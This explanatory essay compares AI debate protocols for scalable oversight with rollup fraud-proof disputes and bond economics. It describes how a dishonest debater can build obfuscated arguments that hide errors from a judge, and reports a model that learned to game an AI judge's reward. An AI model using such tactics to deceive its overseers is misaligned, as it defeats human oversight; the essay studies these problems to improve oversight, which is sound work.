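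*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a recursive protocol in which Bob challenges randomly chosen claims, so he doesn't need to find the error. Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of 99 published papers support it, and that a majority would be enough. If there is really no majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a misreported one. Alice then has to defend that paper with claims of her own, and Bob picks again, until a person can judge what is left. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single misreported one could have changed the result. Bob could then object that the argument was too sensitive, and Alice would lose immediately.

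The authors measure sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case. Over d levels, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would expose a false claim with 99% probability, whereas checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 970,299 judgements. The authors also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Their protocol covers the same problems as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), with the stronger guarantee that honest play is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does.

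This protocol would be useless for a rollup. A computation split into halves is correct only if both halves are, which gives ρ = 2 and log₂ T levels. The number of repetitions then grows in proportion to T, so random checking takes about as much computation as running the whole program. Bisection needs only log₂ T rounds because the challenger knows where to look. An AI debater who can't locate the error loses that advantage, and Li and colleagues recover it only for arguments that still hold when some steps are false.

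Developers already use a simple form of recursive challenge. Li and colleagues point to large-scale mathematics training in 2025, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that each level is easier than the one below. In the study, 32 graduates were given sets of 64 exam questions. On high-school mathematics, 66% of first answers were right. People who wrote critiques comparing two such answers were right 83% of the time, and those who compared two of these critiques were right 91% of the time, in about the same time per question.

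Much of this gain came from having more people work on each question. When Wen and colleagues took a majority vote of five first answers, which required the same amount of work, accuracy was already 82%. Across the five subjects, critiques of critiques were 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points more accurate than such votes, or about one to six questions out of 64. When people reviewed critiques written by Qwen2.5, a model family that is now well out of date, a third level of critique made them less accurate than the second in at least three of the four comparisons. Nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead anyone, so they test whether criticism helps but don't show whether it can beat a determined liar.

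### Who has connected the two fields

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of rollup disputes and AI debate. The closest work is *Refereed Learning*, in which Canetti and colleagues discuss AI debate alongside refereed delegation and its commercial use among competing agents. They don't name rollups, and they say the methods and specific goals of debate research are very different from theirs.

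Canetti and colleagues study a problem that lies between the two fields. A researcher wants to know which of two models predicts protein interactions better, but checking a single prediction takes an expensive experiment. Two competing provers help the researcher draw a fair random sample of the cases on which the models disagree. This requires totals over 2^d possible inputs, which they verify by repeatedly halving the set of inputs. One prover states a total and the subtotal for each half, and the other names a half with a false subtotal. After d rounds, a single input is left to check. The researcher can then choose a model whose error rate is at most slightly above the better model's, with only one experiment. In general, however, the provers need exponential time, and Canetti and colleagues show that no protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid needing it.

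Pairing the individual parts shows where the rollup comparison holds:

| Rollup dispute | AI debate | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Answer | Close | Each is a short statement that rests on work the referee does not repeat |
| Bisection | Choice of the disputed branch | Close | Both end at one small step, if the argument splits cleanly |
| Challenger | Opposing debater | Loose | Anyone can challenge a claim; a debate has one assigned opponent, often a copy of the same model |
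| One-step proof | Human judgement | Loose | Both settle one step, but the base chain computes the result, while people make mistakes and disagree |
| Bond | Training reward | Loose | Both punish losing, but a bond is at stake in each claim, and a reward only shapes later behavior |
| Challenge window | Debate length | Loose | The window gives challengers time to find an error; the length limit only caps the number of statements |
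| Fingerprint of a state | None | Absent | No short code fixes the exact meaning of a sentence; cross-examination is a partial substitute |

The difference between bonds and rewards matters most after training. A rollup claimant who lies can lose the bond for that lie. A model that loses a training debate becomes less likely to argue that way again, which helps only if later questions resemble the ones it trained on. Under the 2018 plan, developers may stop holding debates once training ends, and the model then faces no penalty for a false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the opponent in place. Users would trust Alice's output only if Bob had found no flaw in it, with no person involved in the check. This is closer to how a rollup treats an unchallenged claim, though neither Alice nor Bob has a bond at stake.

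## Errors the honest party cannot locate

A rollup challenger can refute a false claim without understanding what is wrong with it, because rerunning the batch and comparing records leads to the first faulty step. This works whether the claimant forged a balance or hit an obscure software bug. Finding the error takes little more computation than running the program, which the challenger had to do anyway. But the method works only because the program is deterministic. Machine-learning software often gives honest parties slightly different results, and an argument in ordinary language has no shared program to rerun.

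### Honest machines that disagree

People who pay an outside provider to train or run an AI model usually have no guarantee that the provider did the work properly. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) applies refereed delegation to this problem. Two or more providers do the same job, and the client's own computer can act as referee. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, the company that developed the system.

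The obstacle is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Graphics chips split long sums among many parallel units, and different chips split them differently. Two honest providers can thus train the same model on the same data and get different numbers, and one could then lose a dispute over a step that both carried out faithfully.

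Gensyn's remedy is a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of operations wherever it affects the result. Multiplying two matrices, the most common operation in a neural network, produces a grid of numbers, each of which is a long sum. RepOps lets a chip work on many of these sums at once but always adds up the terms within each sum in the same sequence. The chip then can't use all of its parallel units, which costs time. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer jobs took than with standard software:

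| Model | Chip | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100 (more memory) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

At least two providers have to do the whole job, so training the smaller Llama model takes about 3.3 times as much compute as an ordinary run on the A100 and 9.5 times as much on the T4. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much compute as the job itself.

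In a dispute, the providers first compare fingerprints of the model at a few saved points in its training. They rerun the stretch where the fingerprints first differ, saving more points along the way, and repeat this until they reach a single training step. With 20 saved points per level, the reruns total less than 6% of the original job. The providers then compare fingerprints of every operation within that step, and the referee runs at most one of them. Running that operation takes tens of megabytes of memory, while the full model can take many gigabytes.

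RepOps so far works only with 32-bit numbers and a single chip per provider, but developers train large models on many chips, often at lower precision. Even a complete version would prove only that a provider ran the right model on the right data, whereas AI debate has to establish whether the model's answer is true. If the model gives a false answer, two honest providers will both reproduce it and have nothing to dispute.

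### Arguments built to hide their errors

The debater who makes an argument chooses its steps, so an opponent with excellent reasons to think the conclusion false may still have no record to compare those steps with. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this had become a serious problem in their physics debates between people. Dishonest debaters could often construct an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a few fatal errors that neither side could locate.

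A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it has smaller prime factors, but finding them takes vastly more computation. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number X, and argues that there are none below X and none at or above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. If they could always tell, they could keep halving the range until they had factored the number.

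Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument because it looks unlike a normal proof. They also give a more general recipe from formal logic. To defend a false conclusion F, a liar picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of them is false, but only someone who knows whether A is true can say which. The liar can then defend each statement in the same way, giving four statements of which one is false, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 statements is false.

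Suppose a liar defends a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, all of which have to hold. Ten are wrong, but neither debater knows which ten. The most the honest opponent can say about any one step is that it's 99% likely to be sound. A dishonest opponent could attack a correct argument of the same length with the same complaint, that ten unidentified steps are wrong.

| | False argument | Correct argument |
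|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 10 of 1,000 | None |
| Defender's position | Every step is sound | Every step is sound |
| Opponent's position | About ten steps are wrong, but nobody can say which | About ten steps are wrong, but nobody can say which |
| Chance that a randomly chosen step passes a check | 99% | 100% |
| Chance that 50 such steps all pass | 60% | 100% |

The honest debater attacks a false argument in one case and defends a correct one in the other, but the judge hears the same words in both. To have a 95% chance of finding a wrong step in the false argument, the judge would need to check about 260 steps, or 950 if only one step were wrong. A judge who misreads one sound step in a hundred would also find about ten "errors" in the correct argument. As examples, Barnes and Christiano partly write out two honest arguments about physics questions. The largest disagreement over a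 final claim in these arguments is between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge would often need to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

No simple rule solves this problem for the judge. If the defender wins unless someone points to an error, liars can win with long false arguments. If the opponent can win just by saying that there must be an error somewhere, nobody can win with a long argument, even a correct one. The honest debater may well sense that an argument is suspicious, but that sense often comes from having solved many similar problems, and the judge cannot check it.

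Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose any error in it. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. This result is much weaker than the 2018 theorem. With debaters who have realistic computing power, the judge can settle questions in the class MA instead of PSPACE, where MA is roughly NP with random checks added. Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, works within this limit by having the honest debater carry out the entire argument. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs.

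### Prover-estimator debate

A month later, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the honest opponent doesn't have to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely its parts are to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob states the probability that her answer is right, and she earns a small reward in proportion to it.
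2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits her answer into subclaims that support it under an agreed rule, such as "all of these must hold" or "most of these must hold".
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, taking into account how they depend on one another.
4. The judge combines Bob's new estimates under the rule and compares the result with his earlier estimate. Alice gains the difference if it lies in the direction she named and loses it if it lies in the other.
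5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim in place of the answer.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses the gap between this judgement and Bob's estimate, depending on whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. For example, in a short debate where Alice splits her answer only once, the stakes could be 1/16 for the opening reward, 1/4 for the comparison and 1 for the final judgement.

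Suppose Alice presents the false argument with 1,000 steps. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%, and Alice gets no opening reward. He then says that ten steps are wrong and that every set of ten is equally likely. This gives each step a 99% chance of being correct, which is consistent with his 0% for the conclusion, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She now has to pick a step and bet that his 99% is too low or too high. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Betting that it is too high also averages zero, so Alice can't profit from errors she can't find herself.

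Now suppose Alice is right and has good evidence, as in the earlier example where 66 of 99 papers support a claim and a majority is enough. An honest Bob accepts the claim, and Alice earns 1/16. A dishonest Bob says 0% to avoid losing that amount. If he then estimates the papers correctly, they contradict his 0%, and Alice gains 1/4. To stay consistent, he has to pretend that at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support the claim, so his estimate for at least one of them must be 74% or less. Alice picks that paper, says the estimate is too low, and gains at least 0.26 when the judge reads it. Either way, Bob loses more than the 1/16 he was trying to keep.

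The correct argument with 1,000 steps does much worse. Bob can claim that it, like the false one, has ten wrong steps in unknown places. He is now lying, but each of his estimates is only one percentage point off. Alice can gain no more than 0.01 from any step, while Bob has saved 1/16, or about 0.06. Barnes and Christiano's two indistinguishable arguments therefore both fail under this protocol.

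### Stability and what the theorem covers

The 99 papers and the 1,000 steps differ in stability, which limits how much small errors about subclaims can grow. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's estimate for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, his estimate for the main claim is within ρε of the truth. The value of ρ is again about 4 for the papers and is n for a chain of n steps that must all hold.

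The theorem has one part for each kind of prover. If Alice answers honestly, knows the truth of every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument, then over d rounds her expected reward is at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does. In the short debate above, this is the 1/16. And for every strategy that Alice might adopt, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average reward to at most

c/ρ^(d+1) + η,

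where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob can make η as small as he likes by doing more work. Alice therefore earns the most by answering every question correctly, and training that maximizes her reward should push her toward that.

The upper limit on Alice's reward holds even if her argument is unstable. In rollup terms, the protocol puts safety ahead of liveness, because it gives Alice no incentive to defend a false answer but leaves her unable to win with some true ones.

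This result concerns averages over many questions, so an individual false answer can still get through. That may be acceptable for a training signal, but a rollup's bridge could lose all its funds to one false claim. The theorem also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not how to find it. In the proof, Bob's estimates start at even odds and are corrected each time there is a bet with which Alice could beat them. Each correction requires knowing the true answers, so developers can't run this procedure and would have to hope that ordinary training produces a similar strategy.

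Bob's workload is another difficulty. In the proof, each additional subclaim multiplies it by at least four, because he has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. For 99 papers, the factor is at least 4^99, or about 4 × 10^59. Stability requires many pieces of evidence, but the bound on Bob's work is useful only when there are few. The paper leaves open whether a strategy that takes less work could always succeed.

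Bob also has to know what Alice knows. If Alice planted the ten errors in the false argument herself and Bob can't spot them, she can pick one of the wrong steps, say that Bob's 99% is too high, and gain 0.99 even though her answer is false. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving confirmed that the result would not hold if Alice were a much stronger or very different model. The intended setting is two similar models, where Bob can see Alice's reasoning or the material she worked from.

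### How many arguments are stable

Much careful reasoning is unstable. A mathematical proof, a rollup computation, and the contract check from the previous section each fail if a single step fails. Splitting such an argument into halves doesn't help, because each level of splitting contributes a factor of 2, and these factors multiply to the full number of steps.

Li and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that other protocols that treat human judgement as a black box do no better. Suppose Alice's argument is a chain of 1,000 separate human judgements that must all be right, and the judge must reach the correct verdict at least 95% of the time. Even if an honest Bob helps the judge, the two of them must look up at least 900 of the judgements between them.

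Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence do better. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of scientific meta-analyses, in which researchers often drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds. For software, Alice could supply enough tests that Bob's doubts about any one of them would hardly matter.

The paper also proposes making fragile arguments stable by backing every human judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. If each piece is right 90% of the time, a majority of 17 is wrong only about once in 87,000 votes, and a chain of 1,000 such votes is entirely right about 99% of the time. But this requires the errors to be independent. If all 17 pieces behind one unknown step could be wrong together, perhaps because they share a source, the chain would be as fragile as before. The protocol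 doesn't check for independence, and a mistake about it threatens safety too, since the votes may support a false conclusion. Someone has to establish independence by other means, and the paper leaves open how a judge would do so.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020 and that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Jacob Pfau, a coauthor of the UK AISI sketch, asked why the result should not count for more, given that obfuscation now threatens only the ability of true answers to win. Barnes replied that this had been the problem all along, because the 2020 post was about how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge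 could always have been safe by rejecting both.

Barnes has the stronger case, at least for the questions on which debate would be most useful. A protocol that rejects long chains of reasoning is of limited help in supervising a system whose advantage is carrying them out. How much this matters depends on how often a true answer also has a stable argument, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work doesn't settle that. Barnes allowed that the outlook could be better than the physics debates suggested. The honest debaters may have missed more robust arguments based on independent evidence, and the recipe for obfuscation may not work for every false claim.

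### Experiments so far

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model played Alice and Bob, using questions about long reading passages. Training barely changed Alice's behavior, and her average reward stayed mostly below zero. Bob's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear upward trend. Models with three and eight billion parameters also failed to learn, though the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

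Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, but a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak for the task, fits their evidence at least as well. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates stayed near 50% even though he could read the passage. Bob also got more help than the protocol provides, because a stronger model labeled the subclaims in his training debates as true or false. The debates were short and contained no deliberately hidden errors, so the experiment did not test obfuscation.

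Ordinary debate has done better in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems using rewards from an AI judge. When they trained a single model this way, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell, which means it had learned to please the judge. When two models debated, accuracy rose along with the scores. This is good evidence that an opponent can keep a model from exploiting a weak judge. The result doesn't show what happens when the opponent knows that an answer is wrong but can't find the error.

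Irving wrote in the 2025 discussion that experiments since the original work had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscation. Barnes called for well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and for measuring whether debate very reliably gets the right answer, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin. Pfau suggested a test of whether debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters, but not the judge, would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and they would argue about whether it used a particular other theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was also correct, so checking that each step was valid would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to persuade the judge with evidence about which proof a textbook author would naturally choose.

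## Many false claims and the bonds that price them

A challenger who can find the error in any false claim can still lose if there are too many false claims to refute. On an open rollup, one attacker can post claims under any number of identities, known as Sybils, and inventing a false state takes almost no computation. If honest participants refute the claims one at a time, users may wait months for their withdrawals. If they refute them all at once, they may run out of money. Requiring bonds limits how many false claims an attacker can afford, but also who can afford to defend the true one. Offchain Labs and Cartesi have argued for years about how high the bonds should be.

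### Buying delay

The protocol in Arbitrum's 2018 paper discarded any claim that lost a challenge and returned the rollup to its earlier state. An attacker could keep the rollup from ever confirming anything by posting one false claim after another, giving up a bond each time. From 2020, Arbitrum used a version that kept rival claims side by side until all but one had lost, so an honest participant could always force a result eventually. In December 2022, Offchain Labs disclosed how long that could take.

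In the attack described in *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* (Felten, 2022), the attacker needs N identities. One posts a false claim, and the other N − 1 put their bonds on the true one. Each participant can play only one game at a time, so the attacker has the false claimant play the N − 1 accomplices first. Felten pessimistically assumes that attackers can always get their transactions in ahead of honest participants' transactions. Each accomplice takes as long as the clock allows, then loses on purpose. An honest participant can play and beat the false claimant only after all the accomplices have lost.

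The attacker loses N bonds and steals nothing, but nobody can withdraw until the disputes end. Felten put the delay at roughly N challenge periods. The later BoLD paper from Arbitrum put it at about 2N, because both players in a game can use all the time on their clocks. With a challenge period of 6.4 days, an attacker with ten identities could delay withdrawals for two to four months.

### Outspending the honest side

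Playing all the games at once removes this delay, but the honest side then has to pay for them all together and gets its money back only after winning. An attacker can therefore try to make it run out first, in what is called an exhaustion attack. Coutinho distinguishes three resources that the honest side could run out of.

The first expense is computing. A defender may have to rerun part of the computation for each false claim, while the attacker can invent states without running anything. This matters little on Arbitrum One, where Arbitrum estimates that the most demanding part of a dispute takes about $2.50 of rented computing. Such costs could add up only if bonds were cheap enough for an attacker to make a great many false claims.

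Transaction space is harder to buy. Ethereum measures work in units called gas, and every move in a dispute uses some of a block's limited supply. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), a BoLD move used about 500,000 gas when a block held 30 million, so 60 moves filled a block. At that rate, one move against each of a million false claims would have filled every block for 2.3 days, and a dispute takes many moves. Coutinho adds that fees would rise as blocks filled, and that an attacker who produced blocks could include their own moves without paying fees.

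The defender can also run out of bond money. A participant in BoLD must post a new bond at each of a dispute's three levels. If the attacker posts N false claims at one level, the defender may have to post N bonds at the next.

The attacker also has far more to gain, since an attacker who wins can empty the bridge, while a defender who wins gets little more than a refund. Coutinho concludes that an attacker might rationally risk almost everything the rollup holds, and that no defender can be expected to match that sum. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024), a paper on Cartesi's newer protocol, therefore defines "one honest player" as a quantity of resources rather than a person, since an honest participant who runs out of money halfway through a dispute no longer protects anyone.

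### All at once or in a tournament

BoLD pits the true claim against every rival at the same time. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP*, the governance proposal that introduced it, a disputed claim takes at most two challenge periods of about 6.4 days each to settle, plus two days in which the security council can step in and a little time for the moves. That comes to about 15 days, however many Sybils there are. In return, the honest side's costs grow in proportion to the attacker's. At the current settings, an attacker must spend about $6.46 for every dollar the defense spends.

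Optimism's game also runs everything in parallel, but each move needs a bond. An attacker can write a script that attacks the true claim wherever the rules allow, and honest players have to counter every attack with a bond of their own. Coutinho thinks no choice of parameters would give honest players a meaningful advantage. Nehab and colleagues, citing Donno, say the defender needs at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose. In a comparison in *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, Coutinho (2025) has the defender matching the full amount. Both documents come from a competitor of Optimism, but on either figure an attacker with a little over twice the defender's money would win.

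Dave makes the Sybils fight each other. A dispute goes as follows with the settings that Nehab and colleagues recommend:

1. Participants have a week to post rival claims, each with a bond of 3 ETH.
2. The contract puts the claims into groups of four. Each claim plays a bisection game against the other three in its group, all within 18 hours.
3. A claim that fails to win all its games gets a mark against it. After 21 marks, it is out.
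4. The contract regroups the remaining claims, matching those with similar numbers of marks, and starts another round. This continues until one claim is left.

A claim's defender may miss a deadline because an attacker is keeping moves off the base chain, so the contract does not throw out a claim after one loss. Causing one such loss takes at least eight hours of blocking, and Cartesi assumes that an attacker can block moves for a week at most. By its count, a week is enough time to cause 20 losses but not 21.

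The honest side never plays more than three games at a time, and most Sybils lose to other Sybils. If an attacker spends 3 million ETH on a million false claims, Cartesi estimates that the dispute takes 47 rounds and that the honest side needs about 7 ETH for transaction fees and 3 ETH for its bond. Against 4,096 claims, it would need 40 rounds and about 1 ETH less. The cost grows with the logarithm of the number of false claims, so no realistic attacker could exhaust the funds of a defender who has 10 ETH.

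But those 47 rounds take 35 days, and even this figure has weaker support than the protocol's safety. The formal proof guarantees only that a dispute with K permitted marks, groups of G and N claims ends in fewer than

13K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N)

rounds. For a million claims, that is 312 rounds, or nearly eight months. To get the lower number, Nehab and colleagues had a program try every strategy an attacker could use in disputes of up to 4,096 claims. One simple strategy always caused at least as much delay as any other, and they calculated the larger cases on the assumption that it remains the best. This is good evidence, though their recommended settings were not among those the program searched. In 2025 Cartesi also had no complete implementation of Dave, so the fees are estimates.

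The table compares the three designs under an attack that costs 1 million ETH. The figures are Cartesi's.

| Design | Bond to post a claim | Cost to the honest side | Delay | What more money buys the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoLD, as deployed | 3,600 ETH | About 150,000 ETH | 1 week | A false result, if the honest side runs out |
| Optimism's game | 0.08 ETH | 510,000 to 1,000,000 ETH | 1 week | A false result, if the honest side runs out |
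| Dave | 3 ETH | About 10 ETH | 5 weeks | Slightly more delay |

Coutinho's own comparison gives Dave a delay of three weeks. That figure matches a proposed variant with shorter rounds, whose worst case Cartesi has only conjectured.

### How large a bond should be

BoLD looks much better in a single-level version, which Shoup analyzes in *Fraud Proof Protocols*. This version would settle the disputed block with a validity proof instead of narrowing the dispute further. Dave uses the same technique. Shoup is a coauthor of the BoLD paper and wrote the analysis partly in response to Cartesi's comparison.

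Let A be the attacker's budget, B the bond for posting a claim and P the cost of defeating one false claim. The attacker can afford A/B false claims. The honest side has to defeat all of them and post one bond of its own, so its total cost C is at most

C ≤ (A/B) × P + B.

A small bond lets in too many false claims, and a large one is itself a burden on the defender. To estimate P, Shoup counts 26 bisections at 500,000 gas each and 300,000 gas for checking the proof. At a price of 100 billionths of an ETH per unit of gas, this comes to about 1.3 ETH. If the attacker has 3 million ETH, the bond has the following effect:

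| Bond (ETH) | False claims the attacker can afford | Cost of defeating them (ETH) | Total for the honest side (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,300,003 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 39,000 | 39,100 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,950 | 3,950 |
| 3,600 | 833 | 1,083 | 4,683 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 39 | 100,039 |

The best bond follows from the formula. Its two terms, (A/B) × P and B, always multiply to AP, whatever B is. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best choice is

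B = √(AP), which gives C = 2√(AP).

With A = 3 million and P = 1.3, the bond is about 2,000 ETH and the defense costs about 4,000 ETH, so the attacker must spend about 750 times as much as the honest side.

This is a large improvement on the three-level version that Arbitrum One uses, which Cartesi estimates would need about 460,000 ETH against the same attack. If the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, the honest side needs a hundred times as much under three-level BoLD, only ten times as much under the single-level version, and enough for a few more rounds under Dave.

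The formula requires a guess at the attacker's budget. The BoLD paper includes a scheme that avoids this by requiring a bond of P for the first claim, 2P for the second and so on. An attacker who posts N claims then pays about N²P/2. In the worst case, the honest claim comes last and needs a bond of about NP, and defeating the others costs another NP. The total is 2√(2AP), or about 5,600 ETH against the same attacker. That is 41% more than with the ideal fixed bond, but when nobody is attacking, the claimant locks up only 1.3 ETH.

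### Arbitrum One's bonds

Arbitrum One requires 3,600 ETH to post a claim. Entering the second level of a dispute takes another 555 ETH, and entering the third takes 79 ETH. Arbitrum says the first amount is meant to deter delay attacks, and the other two are meant to deter attacks that exhaust honest parties' resources.

A dispute delays every pending withdrawal, including those unrelated to the false claim. To be conservative, Arbitrum assumed that all users would try to withdraw at once. In October 2024, the bridge held about $3.4 billion. If users could have earned 5% a year on that money elsewhere, an extra week's delay would have cost them about $3.27 million. A bond of 3,600 ETH was worth about $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum used, nearly three times that loss.

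The estimate may be more cautious than it looks. Shoup says a false claim delays the single-level version of BoLD by only a few hours unless the attacker can also keep the honest side's moves off the base chain. So an attacker would have to pay for censorship as well as the bond to cause a full week's delay.

The two smaller bonds set the resource ratio, which is the attacker's spending divided by the spending it forces on the honest side. A false claim costs 3,600 ETH and can force the honest side to post a bond of 555 ETH at the second level, a ratio of 6.5. A false claim at that level costs 555 ETH and can force a bond of 79 ETH at the third, a ratio of 7. Arbitrum's official figure of 6.46 also includes transaction fees, at a gas price five times Shoup's.

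Arbitrum originally planned for a ratio of 10, with four levels and challenge bonds of 1,000, 100 and 10 ETH. After further research, the Arbitrum Foundation removed a level and cut the total from 1,110 to 634 ETH. Arbitrum's main documentation page on dispute costs now lists 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH, but its FAQ still has the 1,110 ETH total and the tenfold ratio in places. The FAQ's example of defending against a $1 billion attack with $100 million is therefore out of date. At the current ratio, the defense would take about $155 million.

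Shoup applied the bank-run reasoning to Dave as well. An attacker who posted one false claim could delay a result by 1.75 days without any censorship, and eight false claims could stretch the whole dispute to 12 days. These figures assume the variant with shorter rounds. In the standard version, one false claim would add 8.75 days. The Arbitrum bridge held about 1 million ETH at the time, so a 1.75-day delay during a bank run would have cost users more than 200 ETH, while the attacker would have lost a bond of only 3 ETH.

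A reader asked whether a smaller bond would be enough on an ordinary day. Recent withdrawals averaged about 270 ETH an hour, and Shoup found that the delay would cost users about 1.4 ETH in total. Shoup conceded that this was "even lower than the 3 ETH recommended in the Dave paper." But there had also been a few withdrawals of 100,000 ETH, apparently by the exchange Binance, and delaying one would cost about 24 ETH. Shoup still favored a bond well above 3 ETH, but admitted that the argument was getting into "murky territory". The right bond size depends heavily on whether one plans for an average week or the worst one, and neither side has a principled way to choose.

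### Who can afford to defend

Cartesi's main objection to BoLD is that ordinary people can't post such bonds, which undermines the idea that anyone can be the one honest participant. Coutinho also argues that raising the resource ratio makes this worse. Suppose a dispute at the lowest level costs $1,000 in computing and fees. A tenfold advantage requires bonds of $10,000 at that level, $100,000 at the middle level and $1 million at the top. A hundredfold advantage would require a top bond of $1 billion. Arbitrum itself calculates that a ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of 1 million ETH, which it calls unreasonable.

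Offchain Labs replies that defenders can pool their money. Anyone can set up a contract that collects deposits for a particular claim. Others rerun the computation to check the claim, then add what they can afford. When the contract holds enough, anyone can have it post the claim, and the contributors get their deposits back after the dispute. They don't need to trust the organizer or each other, because each bond in BoLD backs a committed history rather than a person. Anyone can also watch for false claims and alert others without posting a bond.

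Pooling is a good answer to the complaint that the 3,600 ETH bond keeps small defenders out, but it works less well against the exhaustion attack, because a pool must still raise a fixed share of whatever the attacker spends. If each contributor gave 10 ETH, 360 people could fund the first bond. Against an attacker with 1 million ETH, the pool would need about 15,500 people and would have to find them while the clocks were running. Arbitrum's software has an option to make such deposits automatically, but it is listed in the FAQ as not yet available.

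The two sides also disagree about whether anyone would put up the money. Arbitrum's documentation treats everyone with funds on the rollup as a potential defender, since they could all lose those funds. Coutinho stresses that any one defender gains little by winning. Both points are true, which makes the defense a public good. Each user would benefit from it but would rather have someone else lock up the money. In practice, Arbitrum relies partly on institutions. The Foundation planned to run a claimant with community funds, pay other claimants 3% to 4% a year on their bonds, and refund the honest side's fees after an attack.

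Arbitrum's treatment of its smaller rollup, Nova, also supports Cartesi's objection. The Foundation kept an approved list of participants there because Nova held only about $46 million, and bonds high enough to prevent attacks would have been a large share of that. It wrote in its proposal that such bonds would risk centralization, since very few parties would have a reason to take part. Yet it also wrote there that high bonds do not harm decentralization. Pooling may make that true for a rollup with billions of dollars and many wealthy users, but it evidently wasn't enough for Nova.

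Cartesi has the better argument on safety against a very rich attacker, because BoLD can confirm a false claim if its defenders run out of money, while Dave's defenders need almost none. Offchain Labs is more convincing on delay. BoLD's choice is reasonable for a rollup whose users mostly want their money within two weeks and whose largest holders would certainly help defend it.

### Making refutation cheaper

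Bonds have to be high because refuting false claims is expensive. If refuting them became cheap enough, the dispute between the two teams would mostly disappear. Shoup points out that a defender facing many false claims could stop playing dispute games and produce one validity proof for the entire true claim. Arbitrum One posts a claim about once an hour, covering fewer than 15,000 blocks. At April 2025 prices, proving all of those blocks would cost about $150. Shoup multiplies this by ten to be safe and gets 0.75 ETH.

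In the hybrid, the honest side plays bisection games against up to nine false claims and switches to a full proof for ten or more. The defense costs at most 1.8 ETH, and a bond of 0.16 ETH is enough. Shoup considers the hybrid better than both single-level BoLD and Dave by most measures. The hybrid depends on the software that creates and checks the proofs, so Shoup suggests keeping a security council as a backstop. Proving every claim would cost up to $14 million a year, so a rollup might still prefer to wait for a challenge.

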